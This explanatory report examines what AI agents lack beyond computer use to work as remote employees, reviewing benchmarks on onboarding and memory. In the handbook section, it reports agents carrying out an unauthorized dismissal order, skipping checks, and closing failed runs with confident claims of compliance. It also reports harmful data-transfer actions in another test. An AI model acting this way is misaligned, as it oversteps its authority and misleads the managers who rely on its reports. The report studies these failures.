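# What an AI agent needs, beyond operating a computer, to replace a remote employee

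## What a drop-in remote worker is, and what operating a computer leaves out

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that could fill a remote job as a new hire would, without the employer redesigning the job around it. Remote jobs are the obvious candidates because nearly everything that passes between a remote employee and a company, from documents to meetings, already goes through a computer. An agent that can operate a computer can therefore access the work, but it may still be unable to do the job. Employees also learn how their company does things, remember what happened last month, take correction, and find and prioritize work that needs doing. They keep projects on course for weeks, know when to ask, and get answers from busy colleagues.

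In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the coming decade of AI, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner described an agent that joins a company and goes through onboarding like a human hire. It messages colleagues on Slack and uses the company's software. Given a big project, it works on its own for the equivalent of several weeks and comes back with the project done. Aschenbrenner expected something like this by 2027.

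The "drop-in" part of the name rests on an economic argument. Aschenbrenner reasoned that a company has to change its workflows and build infrastructure before it gets much value from weaker systems. A system that can take an employee's place needs little of this, because the accounts, shared documents and manager are already there. He thought companies might still be integrating the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived, in which case the economic value of AI would jump. This argument sets a demanding standard for the agent, because a company still has to change some of its workflows if someone must write out each task in full, collect the files and check on the agent every morning.

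### How an agent operates a computer

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. The harness is the software that supplies the model's input, runs the actions it chooses, returns the results and determines when to stop. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, and its size is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, everything in the context window disappears unless the agent or the harness has stored it elsewhere.

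Computer use means working with ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through equivalent commands. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real operating systems, the basic actions are click, type, scroll, drag and wait, according to the summary *OSWorld* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) uses a typical setup on a harder successor to the benchmark. A program called a harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, the model replies with an action, and the harness performs it, waits three seconds and takes the next screenshot. This repeats for up to 500 steps. Some configurations let the model send several actions in one step.

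Agents do much of this work without using a mouse. Epoch AI pointed out that terminal commands and Python scripts can handle much of the original OSWorld benchmark. On its successor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. The method hardly matters to an employer, as long as the right record ends up in the right system.

### The three ingredients since 2024

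Aschenbrenner named three things that the chatbots of 2024 lacked, and he thought using a computer was perhaps the most straightforward of them. When OSWorld, a test of computer use, first appeared, people completed 72.36% of its tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the test.

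Those tasks are short, with a median of about two minutes for a person. XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 from 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, using an old reimbursement portal, matching receipts in the email inbox against bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency. Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks, the best result in the June 2026 tests.

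Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as finished only if the agent passes all of its roughly 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, so an agent that fills in the whole claim but forgets one receipt gets most of the partial credit but no strict credit. Even strong models score much lower on the strict measure. On a revised set of tasks from August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on the partial measure and 41.7% on the strict one, according to figures that the AI software company Vellum took from Anthropic's announcement.

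The next model, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has the best recent result. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts it at 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. This is a partial score on what the table labels the offline set, and the table gives no strict score. It means that the leading models now get most of the individual steps right, but given the 36-point gap for Fable 5.1, it should not be read as nine tasks in ten completed.

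The second ingredient was thinking for far longer. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a few hundred tokens, roughly what GPT-4 could use coherently, equal a few minutes of thought, hundreds of thousands equal a working week, and millions equal months. Models now produce tokens on that scale, but they get much less done than the conversion implies. Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per task on OSWorld 2.0, or some 37 hours of thought by this measure. The tasks take a skilled person under two hours, yet it left four in five unfinished. The comparison is rough, since some of those tokens are commands rather than thought. Still, the extra output mostly led to partial progress, and GPT-5.5 came within about five points of Opus 4.8's partial score with a sixth of the tokens.

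Agents have done better on long tasks when a computer can check the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in prerelease testing, the new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that software can verify every step. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 works on ambiguous problems for days. Early users' accounts agree, but Franzen notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic selected them. He suggests that engineering teams measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent. The second measure comes close to testing whether the agent is a drop-in worker.

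The remaining problem is onboarding. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, who has not read the company's documents or chat history or talked to the team, and who would be much more useful after a month. He suggested that a very long context window might help, because it could hold the documents and message history. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window of more than a million tokens when he wrote. Claude Fable 5, a leading model of mid-2026, accepts up to a million, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on its release from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is about the size he had in mind, but onboarding is still a problem because a window holds only what someone has put into it, and much of what a new hire learns in the first month is not in any document.

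### Completing a project and holding a job

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole pieces of paid work. It contains 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis, and the median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

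In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The agents' faults were often crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, roughly double the 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and the 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is strong evidence that agents can produce professional work.

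The index is weaker evidence about employment because of how Mazeika and colleagues chose the projects. The freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs and files, so the material was sufficient. The agents' prompt included the instruction "Do not ask any questions." The researchers excluded open-ended roles, work that requires a team, work that requires dealing with the client or the client's live systems, and work whose value shows only after some time, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also decided against sorting the projects by the standard American database of occupations, because it describes long-term workers' continuing responsibilities, which do not divide into self-contained assignments.

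These exclusions make sense for a test that others must be able to repeat. In one respect they make the index harder than the market, because the researchers also dropped content writing, much of which AI could already do. But the exclusions remove most of what separates an employee from a contractor with a perfect brief. Before each project existed, somebody noticed a need, worked out what was wanted and gathered the files. A score of 41.3% doesn't measure how well an agent can do that. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system that automated every project in the index could still do worse than people on the kinds of work they left out.

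OSWorld 2.0 tests a little of what operating a computer leaves out. In 10 of its 108 tasks the situation changes while the agent is working, and 6 test whether the agent stops to consult the user. XLANG Lab found that the agents of June 2026 lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, but seldom failed at clicking or coding. Later models score much higher, but these are the faults to expect from an agent that handles software well and understands the wider job poorly. Researchers disagree about which missing capability holds agents back most.

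### A week in an operations job

An invented example shows where the work requires each capability. An operations analyst is two months into a remote job at a company that sells restaurant equipment.

When a remote employee's manager asks for the usual report on late deliveries, she exports two tables, joins them and pastes a chart into the slides. Those steps are computer use, but she also has to know which date to use. The shipping database has a "due date" column, but the company counts lateness from the date the salesperson promised the customer, which is stored in another system. No document explains this. A warehouse supervisor told her in her second week. Learning such things is part of onboarding, and so is getting the access that comes with her seat, meaning her role in the company and the accounts and permissions that determine what she can view and change.

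On Tuesday, one carrier's figures look twice as high as they should. She saw this problem a month ago and remembers that the carrier sends its file twice after a public holiday, so she deletes the duplicates. An agent would need persistent memory to do the same, because the session in which it first solved the problem would be long over. In the afternoon she writes a report on returns and leaves out warranty replacements. Her manager once corrected her for including them in a different report, and she sees that the reason applies here too. To do this, an agent would need more than a memory of the correction. It would need to have become better at the work, as she has, which is called continual learning.

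Wednesday starts with no requests, so she browses the returns data and notices that one model of fryer comes back unusually often from a single region. She shows proactivity by starting to find out why without being asked. Then finance wants a cost breakdown, the sales director wants a forecast, and the month-end figures are due. Her standing instruction to keep deliveries running smoothly is an open-ended mandate, with no order of priority for these tasks. She does the month-end figures first because other people cannot start without them, and leaves the fryers until next week.

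She spends Thursday on a move to a new carrier, a project now in its fourth week. In the first week the team agreed to switch the northern depots last. No one has mentioned this since, but the price table she builds today has to fit that decision. Keeping work consistent over a long project is called coherence. Filling in the carrier's form is an underspecified task, because the form requires a minimum yearly volume that nobody has given her and doesn't specify a date format. She asks about the volume, since a wrong figure would bind the company to a bad contract, and chooses the date format herself.

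In asynchronous communication, replies can come late, out of order or not at all. Suppose a remote employee emails the manager of the northern depots on Tuesday and has no answer by Friday. She sends a shorter message with one question, tries the deputy, who is online, and tells her own manager which part of the plan is waiting for the reply.

Little of what the analyst did on screen that week was difficult. A freelancer, or an agent that does well on the Remote Labor Index, could have produced Monday's report from a brief that explained the promised dates, but someone who already knew the job would have had to write that brief. Mistakes would also have been hard to spot, since a report that counts lateness from the wrong column looks as finished as a correct one. The table lists the capabilities, with examples of failures drawn mostly from her week.

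| Capability | What it takes in | What it produces | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | A goal and the current state of the screen or files | Clicks, keystrokes and commands that change a file or record | A wrong entry in a form, or a form that never goes off |
| Onboarding | Documents, message history, colleagues' explanations, accounts and permissions | Knowledge of the company's own rules, and the access the job requires | A tidy report that counts lateness from the wrong date |
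| Persistent memory | Facts and events from earlier sessions | The right fact when a later task needs it | The agent investigates the duplicate file afresh after every holiday |
| Continual learning | Corrections and the results of past work | Better work on new cases as well as the corrected one | Warranty replacements turn up again in the next report |
| Proactivity | Signs of a problem that nobody has pointed out | Useful work that nobody assigned | The agent sits idle until the next prompt, or busies itself with work nobody wants |
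| Setting priorities | An open-ended mandate and competing demands | An order of work, including what to leave for later | Easy requests get done while the month-end figures run late |
| Coherence | Aims, facts and decisions from weeks of work | Later steps that fit the earlier ones | A price table that moves the northern depots first |
| Judging when to ask | An underspecified task, the cost of a mistake and the cost of an interruption | A question to the right person, or a safe assumption | A guess at the contract volume, or a question about the date format |
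| Asynchronous communication | Late, partial or missing replies | Answers that let the work go on, and colleagues who know where it stands | The project stalls behind one unanswered email |

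## Onboarding: finding out how the company works

New hires learn a lot from colleagues, as the operations analyst did when the warehouse supervisor told her about the promised dates. Files and permissions can give an agent only part of what new hires learn.

### What a new hire acquires

Workplace psychologists call this process organizational socialization. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 256 studies of it and combines the results of 183. The paper divides a newcomer's adjustment into four parts. Role clarity means understanding one's role, and task mastery means having the skills and knowledge to do the job with confidence. Social acceptance means having built relationships with colleagues, and perceived fit means feeling that one suits the organization.

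Newcomers' task mastery has a correlation of 0.38 with their job performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is 0.35 for social acceptance and 0.23 for role clarity. Favoritism could explain part of the link with social acceptance, since other people rate the performance. But colleagues also seem to do much of the teaching. Training newcomers as a group, away from the workplace, has a correlation of only 0.10 with task mastery, compared with 0.29 for learning from experienced colleagues who act as role models and make the newcomer feel valued. Mentoring and support from colleagues are associated with better adjustment on all four measures. These are correlations, and capable newcomers may attract more help. Still, a company that gives an agent every training document would probably be leaving out a large part of what people get.

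### A seat with its own permissions

Access is the easiest part of human onboarding to copy. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for running agents inside companies. Each agent gets a defined identity and explicit permissions, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* adds that one system manages access for both human employees and agents. OpenAI argues that companies are slowed down by how they build and run agents rather than by the models' intelligence, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells the platform.

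An agent's software permissions often let it do more than the company allows. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on business workflows, includes an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20, but the payment tool accepts a $60 payment. An agent that makes this payment has broken the rule, even if a refund later restores the balance. Similarly, an approval is valid only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, covers the specific operation, and arrives before the operation happens. Human employees' accounts also let them do things they shouldn't, and they rely on knowing the rules.

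### Handbooks and skill files

The simplest way to teach an agent a company's rules is to have it read them. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 tasks in ten fictional companies. Each task comes with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The longest is about 79,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window. The agent receives a short request, such as handling the day's emails according to the handbook, and has access to the company's files, email and chat. Programs then check that the agent did everything the handbook requires and nothing it forbids.

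In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check in 36.2% of attempts. The best score was 21.9% when the benchmark was released in June, so agents are improving quickly at this. They also get most of each job right. Allowing one failed check per attempt roughly doubled the scores of the leading June models.

In many of the failures, the agent found the relevant rule and broke it anyway. One handbook allows only the HR director or one named specialist to authorize a dismissal. When a vice president without that authority emailed an order to dismiss someone immediately, GPT-5.5 obeyed in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one of these runs, it searched for the required authorization, found none and went ahead. In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly looked up who had approved an expense, then mistook the junior analyst who had spent the money for the finance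 controller. Other agents skipped a check and assumed it would have passed. Nearly all the failed runs ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook, so a manager who read only the reports would think the onboarding had worked.

Unlike a handbook, a skill file contains instructions for only one kind of task, and the agent loads it when such a task comes up. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes using skill files to pass on institutional knowledge, including unwritten team habits and the reasons for old decisions. This depends on someone writing the files well. In *SkillsBench* (2026), files curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When an agent wrote the file in one session and used it in a fresh one, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no file.

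Automatically written instructions can work better than that. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) reports a 60.7% pass rate on the same benchmark with files optimized by software, against 56.4% with human-curated files and 45.5% with none. Files the agent wrote without this optimization again did worst, at 42.9%. An agent can apparently end up with good instructions, but its first draft may be worse than having none.

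The agent also has to pick the right file. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents were first told to load the right files, then left to decide for themselves, and then given irrelevant files in the selection as well. Performance dropped substantially across these conditions, although the right files were always available. A large company could easily have thousands of such files, some of them contradictory. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes a single shared store of procedures that people maintain and agents consult. It has not yet been tested in a real company with overlapping policies and conflicting sources.

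### Finding the right file on a full drive

A new hire with access to a shared drive still has to find the files that a task requires. Many tests of agents pick out those files in advance, because the person who writes the task also chooses the material. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much difference this selection makes by building the company first and adding the tasks afterwards.

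Hua and Lian created PharmaCo from historical records donated by a real pharmaceutical company, which they rewrote so that no record matched a real product or person. What an agent can see depends on the version of PharmaCo's materials, the date and the employee's seat. In the quality control seat, for example, it can see 775 files, most of them on shared drives.

Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, including an audit of a supplier change and an assessment of a product's shelf life. The tasks have 72 criteria in total, which test whether the work is ready for sign-off. For every task, each expert also selected the files an agent would need, typically nine. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did each task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for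 a total of 192 runs. Hua and Lian counted the evidence for a criterion as read only if the agent had opened a complete set of the sources needed for that criterion.

| Result | Everything the employee could see | An expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Needed evidence read | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria met | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Failures without reading the evidence | 175 | 63 |
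| Failures after reading the evidence | 97 | 133 |
| Files and records opened per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well with the full drive and with just the experts' files, so the hundreds of extra files don't seem to have confused them. Hua and Lian checked whether the difference in how often agents found the evidence could alone explain the gap in scores. On the full drive, agents met 84.2% of criteria when they had read the evidence and 23.2% when they hadn't, since there is sometimes another route to the right answer. If they had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' files (90.4% of the time), they would have met 0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2%, or about 78.4%, of the criteria. With the experts' files, agents actually met 76.9% before statistical adjustment, so the difference in finding the evidence is enough to explain the whole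 gap.

Reasoning still matters a great deal, because agents given the experts' files had read the evidence in 133 of their 200 failures. GPT-5.6 Sol read the needed evidence 22.3 percentage points more often with those files than on the full drive, but the share of criteria it met rose by only 6.9 points. Success rates after reading the evidence were nearly equal in the two setups, but that comparison is also imperfect, because the evidence agents find on a full drive may belong to the easier criteria. The experiment does show that a test with preselected files hides a weakness that an employer would notice. Such a test can also hide differences between agents. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points on the full drive but by only 7.7 with the experts' files.

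Giving an agent only selected files can even make its work worse. On a task about defending a validation, the agents scored 13 points lower with the files experts had selected than with the full drive, though they read the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that help make sense of the evidence. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed the score on the same task by 6.6 points on average. For another task, one expert's first selection lacked a document that all 14 of the task's criteria depended on. A manager who attaches a few files to a request could easily leave out a necessary document too.

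These findings come from only eight tasks at one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point gap in criteria met runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, and with so few tasks that range is approximate. Leaving out any single task keeps the gap between 6.4 and 11.8 points, so its direction is more certain than its size. Pharmaceutical companies also write down an unusual amount, so finding files might matter less at a company where more of the knowledge is in people's heads. The agents had no colleague to ask where a file was, which is what many new employees would do first.

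### Facts that no document states

PharmaCo was also easier because reviewers checked that the files visible to the employee contained enough evidence for each criterion, and filled any gaps. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on facts that a company's documents leave out. They generated a fictional company with its sales records, support tickets and recorded calls, and wrote questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

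One question is what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows zero. But on a recorded call, a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to fifteen. The customer opened urgent tickets in four months, so the correct answer is the maximum, 15%. To find it, an agent has to doubt the contract record, find the promise among 23 calls and apply the rule to the tickets.

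Claude Fable 5.1 did well on such questions. In one of its two setups, it got 18 of 24 attempts right, including all 12 in which the clue was a remark on a call. All six failures came from two questions in which several records look alike and nothing explicitly identifies the right one. In one, a customer has received several renewal offers, and the agent has to notice that only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. Across twelve combinations of model and software, only one of 72 attempts at these two questions succeeded. The strongest agents searched less on these two than on any other question and never said they were unsure. They seem to have stopped at the first plausible record, whereas an employee sorting through the offers by hand would probably check the dates. The test covers only eight questions about one generated company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues work for the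 firm that develops the test.

Some knowledge is only available from people. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a business's records and a simulated client, and asked them to build a customer-service agent that follows the business's rules. The best agent's customer-service agents passed 23.9% of the test conversations. An expert working from the correct rules reached 82.2%, which is closer to a ceiling than to normal human performance. On the largest collection of records, the agents opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches, which miss any rule worded unexpectedly.

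They seldom asked the client questions either, though in some tasks only the client knew certain requirements. Agents that asked nothing scored 0.16 on average, and those that asked at least four questions scored 0.50. Better agents may also ask more questions, so asking may not explain the whole difference. But one agent searched three times for a memo on a minimum funding amount, decided that the missing information was part of the task, and delivered its work without the figure, which the client would have given as $2,500 if asked.

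A real workplace also has habits that people may never think to mention. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that several teams at a large technology company used as a permanent colleague. The unspoken rules for how people worked together were one source of trouble.

### Rules that change without notice

Onboarding also has to cover changes to what the agent has already learned. Suppose the sales director at the restaurant-equipment company writes to everyone: "Northern customers have agreed to two extra days until the new depot opens." The message changes which deliveries count as late, though it doesn't mention the report on late deliveries. An agent that searches for the lateness policy will find the old rule and no sign that it is out of date.

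Policies often change without an explicit announcement. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) notes that governments seldom announce a policy change as such, and that local documents often adapt a central directive without citing its number. Companies can be even less formal. In the interviews for *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), three participants described a formal document on the use of language models. Most companies had communicated their policies only in conversation, by email or in a company-wide announcement.

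Agents miss changes even when the text they are reading points to them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes a task in which an agent has to check a policy before sending members' data abroad. In one run, Gemini 4 read an outdated version of the policy. That version stated that amendments were in a change log, which Gemini 4 could have opened with the same tool but didn't. Of 36 runs of this task, 15 ended in a harmful action.

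*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) found a similar habit in agents that search the web. It compared two kinds of request about events such as the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare in March 2026. Direct questions asked whether the person was alive. Indirect requests only depended on the answer, such as a request to suggest veteran British computer scientists to write a foreword. With high reasoning effort, nearly all the agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions correctly. Accuracy on the indirect requests was lower by a median of 27.5 points, mostly because the agents never checked. Public news differs from company email, but an agent with this habit would probably miss the sales director's message too.

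Sometimes a company's own approval process keeps a new rule from the agent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked the identities of a financial firm's customers. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but the new policy could not enter the store that the agent searched until a person approved it. Meanwhile, the agent kept imposing the check. The proposed remedy is to treat an unapproved new version as a warning and send the affected cases to a person.

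An agent also needs to know who has authority over what, so that it doesn't simply follow the latest message. In one HANDBOOK.md task, the handbook's author changes a procedure by email, and the agent should follow the change. The vice president also emails an order to dismiss someone, which the agent should refuse.

### One agent onboarding another

People currently do most of the work of preparing files and instructions for agents. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) tests giving this work to another agent. The agent being prepared handles requests for prior authorization, in which an insurer checks whether a genetic test is medically necessary. It logs in to a simulated portal for doctors, reads a patient's record, and either fills in the request form or stops and reports what is wrong with the record. Earlier research found that agents often submit such forms despite errors.

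The training agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had 12 rounds to improve a working agent using 20 practice cases. In each round it changed either the working agent's instructions, its underlying model or its harness. The working agent then attempted all 20 cases, and a separate program returned scores and comments. The training agent read these and the logs, then kept or reversed the change. At the end it chose one version, which Arora and Liu tested on 180 new cases stored on another machine. The records could contain 23 types of error, more than the number of practice cases, so memorizing the examples would not have been enough. The training agent also had to cut the cost per case from 94 cents to about 4 cents.

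Half of the score is the share of the 39 valid requests that the agent submits with every field correct, and half is the share of the 141 faulty requests that it stops for the right reason. Arora and Liu repeated the onboarding three times with the same practice cases.

| Repeat | Score | Valid requests submitted (of 39) | Submitted without error | Faulty requests correctly stopped | Cost per case |
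|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.323 | 18 | 0 | 64.5% | $0.069 |
| 2 | 0.501 | 37 | 10 | 74.5% | $0.032 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 2 | 0 | 39.7% | $0.052 |

The starting setup, Gemini 3.5 Flash with an unmodified harness, scored 0.319. The best repeat therefore produced a clearly better agent at a 29th of the cost, while the worst produced one that hardly submitted anything. Random variation between tests explains little of this difference. When Arora and Liu tested the agent from the first repeat three times, it scored between 0.323 and 0.340.

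Much of the spread seems to come from how the training agent used its 12 rounds. Across six onboarding runs, it tried a different model in 24 rounds, 15 of which ended in a crash or a discarded change. It sometimes declared the job finished or impossible before using all its rounds, and it rarely changed the harness. It had no internet access, so it could not give the working agent the list of diagnosis codes that a perfect form requires. The strict cost target pushed it towards cheap, unreliable models, and an employer willing to pay more might see steadier results. Three repeats are too few to say how often onboarding would go wrong.

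An unreliable onboarding method could still be useful, because a company could run it several times, keep the best-prepared agent, and copy that agent as often as it likes. To identify the best one, the company would need test cases with known answers, as Arora and Liu had. For a job like the operations analyst's, someone would first have to write them.

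## Memory that lasts between sessions

Even if an agent stores what it learned during onboarding, in a later session it sees only what its memory system wrote down and retrieves for the current request (*Your Agents Are Aging Too*, 2026).

Suppose the restaurant-equipment company sends a customer, a hotel chain, a delivery report by the tenth of each month. In March the chain's controller adds a line to a long email about invoices: "From April we'll need the report by the fifth." Handling this fact well takes up to five steps, and each can fail.

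### One deadline in five steps

The agent first has to decide whether to record the line. It is working on invoices, so it may discard the line as irrelevant. But recording a permanent new deadline would be wrong if the controller had wanted the report early only this month, because of an audit. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) gives an agent four options for such information: keep it, use it once, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. An outside source can confirm facts about the world, but only the user can explain an ambiguous request.

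A stored note such as "report due on the fifth" should also include the client's name, the month the new deadline takes effect, and who announced it. Without the name, an agent that serves several clients may apply the date to the wrong one. The memory store can also change when a company upgrades the model behind it or moves its contents to another system. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* found no benchmark that includes such events.

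Memory systems usually search for entries that resemble the current request. "Prepare the hotel chain's report" should retrieve the new deadline, but "plan my first week of April" may not, because it mentions neither the client nor the report. *Keep It InMind* gives the example of a user with a tree-nut allergy who later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons traditionally contain almond flour, but many memory systems supply the recipe without a warning because the allergy entry is too unlike the request for the search to find it.

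Revision matters because the store still holds the old deadline. *PACMI* (2026) observes that an outdated entry can remain highly relevant to a request, so a search will still find it. Other entries may also depend on the old deadline. If the agent has a note to collect the warehouse figures on the seventh, that date is now too late.

The controller might not mention the deadline, and write only that the board, which reads the report before it meets, has moved its meeting to the sixth. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 changes that users only implied. In one, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the test questions correctly. When a change concerned the old fact itself, as in a move, and the question was whether that fact still held, the model was right 92% of the time.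 When a request assumed the old fact, the model objected only 30% of the time. A colleague who asks for "the report for the tenth" is likewise assuming the old date.

Chao and colleagues also examined how LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested, handles outdated entries. When new information came in, LightMem found the matching outdated entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The team's own prototype determines which older entries still hold each time a new fact arrives. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, from 8.7% to 68.0% on a test that the same team designed.

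The last step is deletion. The agent should keep the old deadline, because if someone asks in June whether the February report, sent on the eighth, was late, it needs to know that the deadline was then the tenth. *PACMI* therefore keeps outdated entries as history. But the agent must delete data when, for example, the hotel chain leaves and asks the company to erase its data. By then the agent may have copied the data into summaries, notes and drafts, and deleting the original entry doesn't remove those copies.

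### What each design costs and gets wrong

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compared several memory designs on simulated work in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. An agent learned a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and needed it in a later one, where it could find the fact only in its memory. In the hardest tasks, the fact changed between the two sessions. A program checked whether the agent took the right action.

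| Design | Cost per 1,000 sessions | Success when a fact had changed | Success when a support task needed several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | $0.46 | 0–5% | 0% |
| Full transcripts in the context window | $1.26 | 100% | 60% |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | $0.95 | 80–100% | 30% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | $0.73 | 30–95% | 30% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | $0.66 | 70–100% | 80% |

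The ranges cover three models and all three kinds of work. The costs and the last column come from one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, on customer support. The study is small, with scripted users and histories of only four to six sessions, so the differences between designs are more informative than the exact scores.

A longer context window is the simplest design, because the harness includes the whole history each time. The agent can tell from the order of the messages which deadline was given last. But this was the most expensive option even with a handful of short sessions, and a job produces far more text than any current window can hold. Long contexts can also cause mix-ups. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a sales report and an engineering report in the same window. When it has to "update the Q4 spreadsheet", it may pick the wrong one.

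When the window fills up, the harness can replace older material with a summary. This requires an extra model call and loses details. A summary of the March email would probably keep the outcome of the invoice dispute but could easily omit the line about the fifth. Once the original text is gone, no later search can recover that line. Summaries handle changed facts well when they include them, because each rewrite tends to keep only the latest value. The summarizer's quality matters a great deal. When Mishra and Mishra cut off old text instead of having a model summarize it, success on changed facts was between 0 and 15%.

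An agent can also keep note files, such as a page for each client, and edit them as it learns. People can read and correct these files, which makes them attractive to a company, but the agent has to spend time opening and searching them. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that searched memory files needed 17.0 turns per task, compared with 13.9 when the harness inserted relevant entries into the prompt, and had a slightly lower success rate. Repeated editing can also introduce errors, so that "from April" becomes "in April" and later disappears. As a safeguard, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) proposes that the agent edit documents on each topic while the software preserves the original records and links the documents to them.

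Searchable stores hold many separate entries and return those closest to the request. They are cheap, but a search may return both "due on the tenth" and "due on the fifth" without showing which is current. This problem persists in newer models. In a check on changed facts in customer support, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 75% of cases with search and in 100% with either summaries or the fact store.

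The fact store avoids the conflict by overwriting the old value, but it depends on extracting the right facts. In IT operations, Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction rules with a general-purpose language model, and the success rate on tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%. Combining the fact store with search did worse on changed facts than the fact store alone, because the search retrieved the outdated values.

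Graphs of dated facts keep both the old and new values when a fact changes. The memory system Zep, for example, links things such as a client and a deadline and records when each link held. It can record that a deadline was on the tenth until March and on the fifth from April. But *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) points out that the graph loses the reason for a change, its conditions and its approval, because they don't fit into such a link. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven designs using small open models and found that none was best at everything. A graph of linked entities gave the best answers about long conversations, but it could take 10 to 100 times as long as other designs.

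### Answering questions and doing the work

Most memory tests consist of questions about old conversations. These tests are easier than work because a question like "When is the hotel chain's report due?" shows the agent that there is a deadline to look for, while a manager who asks for the report gives no such hint.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding question-answering test of memory. It uses recordings of agents working on customized websites, including an online shop's administration pages and an office service portal. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague could answer about page layouts, procedures, the effects of actions and recurring pitfalls. The longest histories of recorded work contain about 115 million tokens, more than a hundred times what fits in a million-token context window. Without any history, the best model answered 14.1% of the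 questions correctly.

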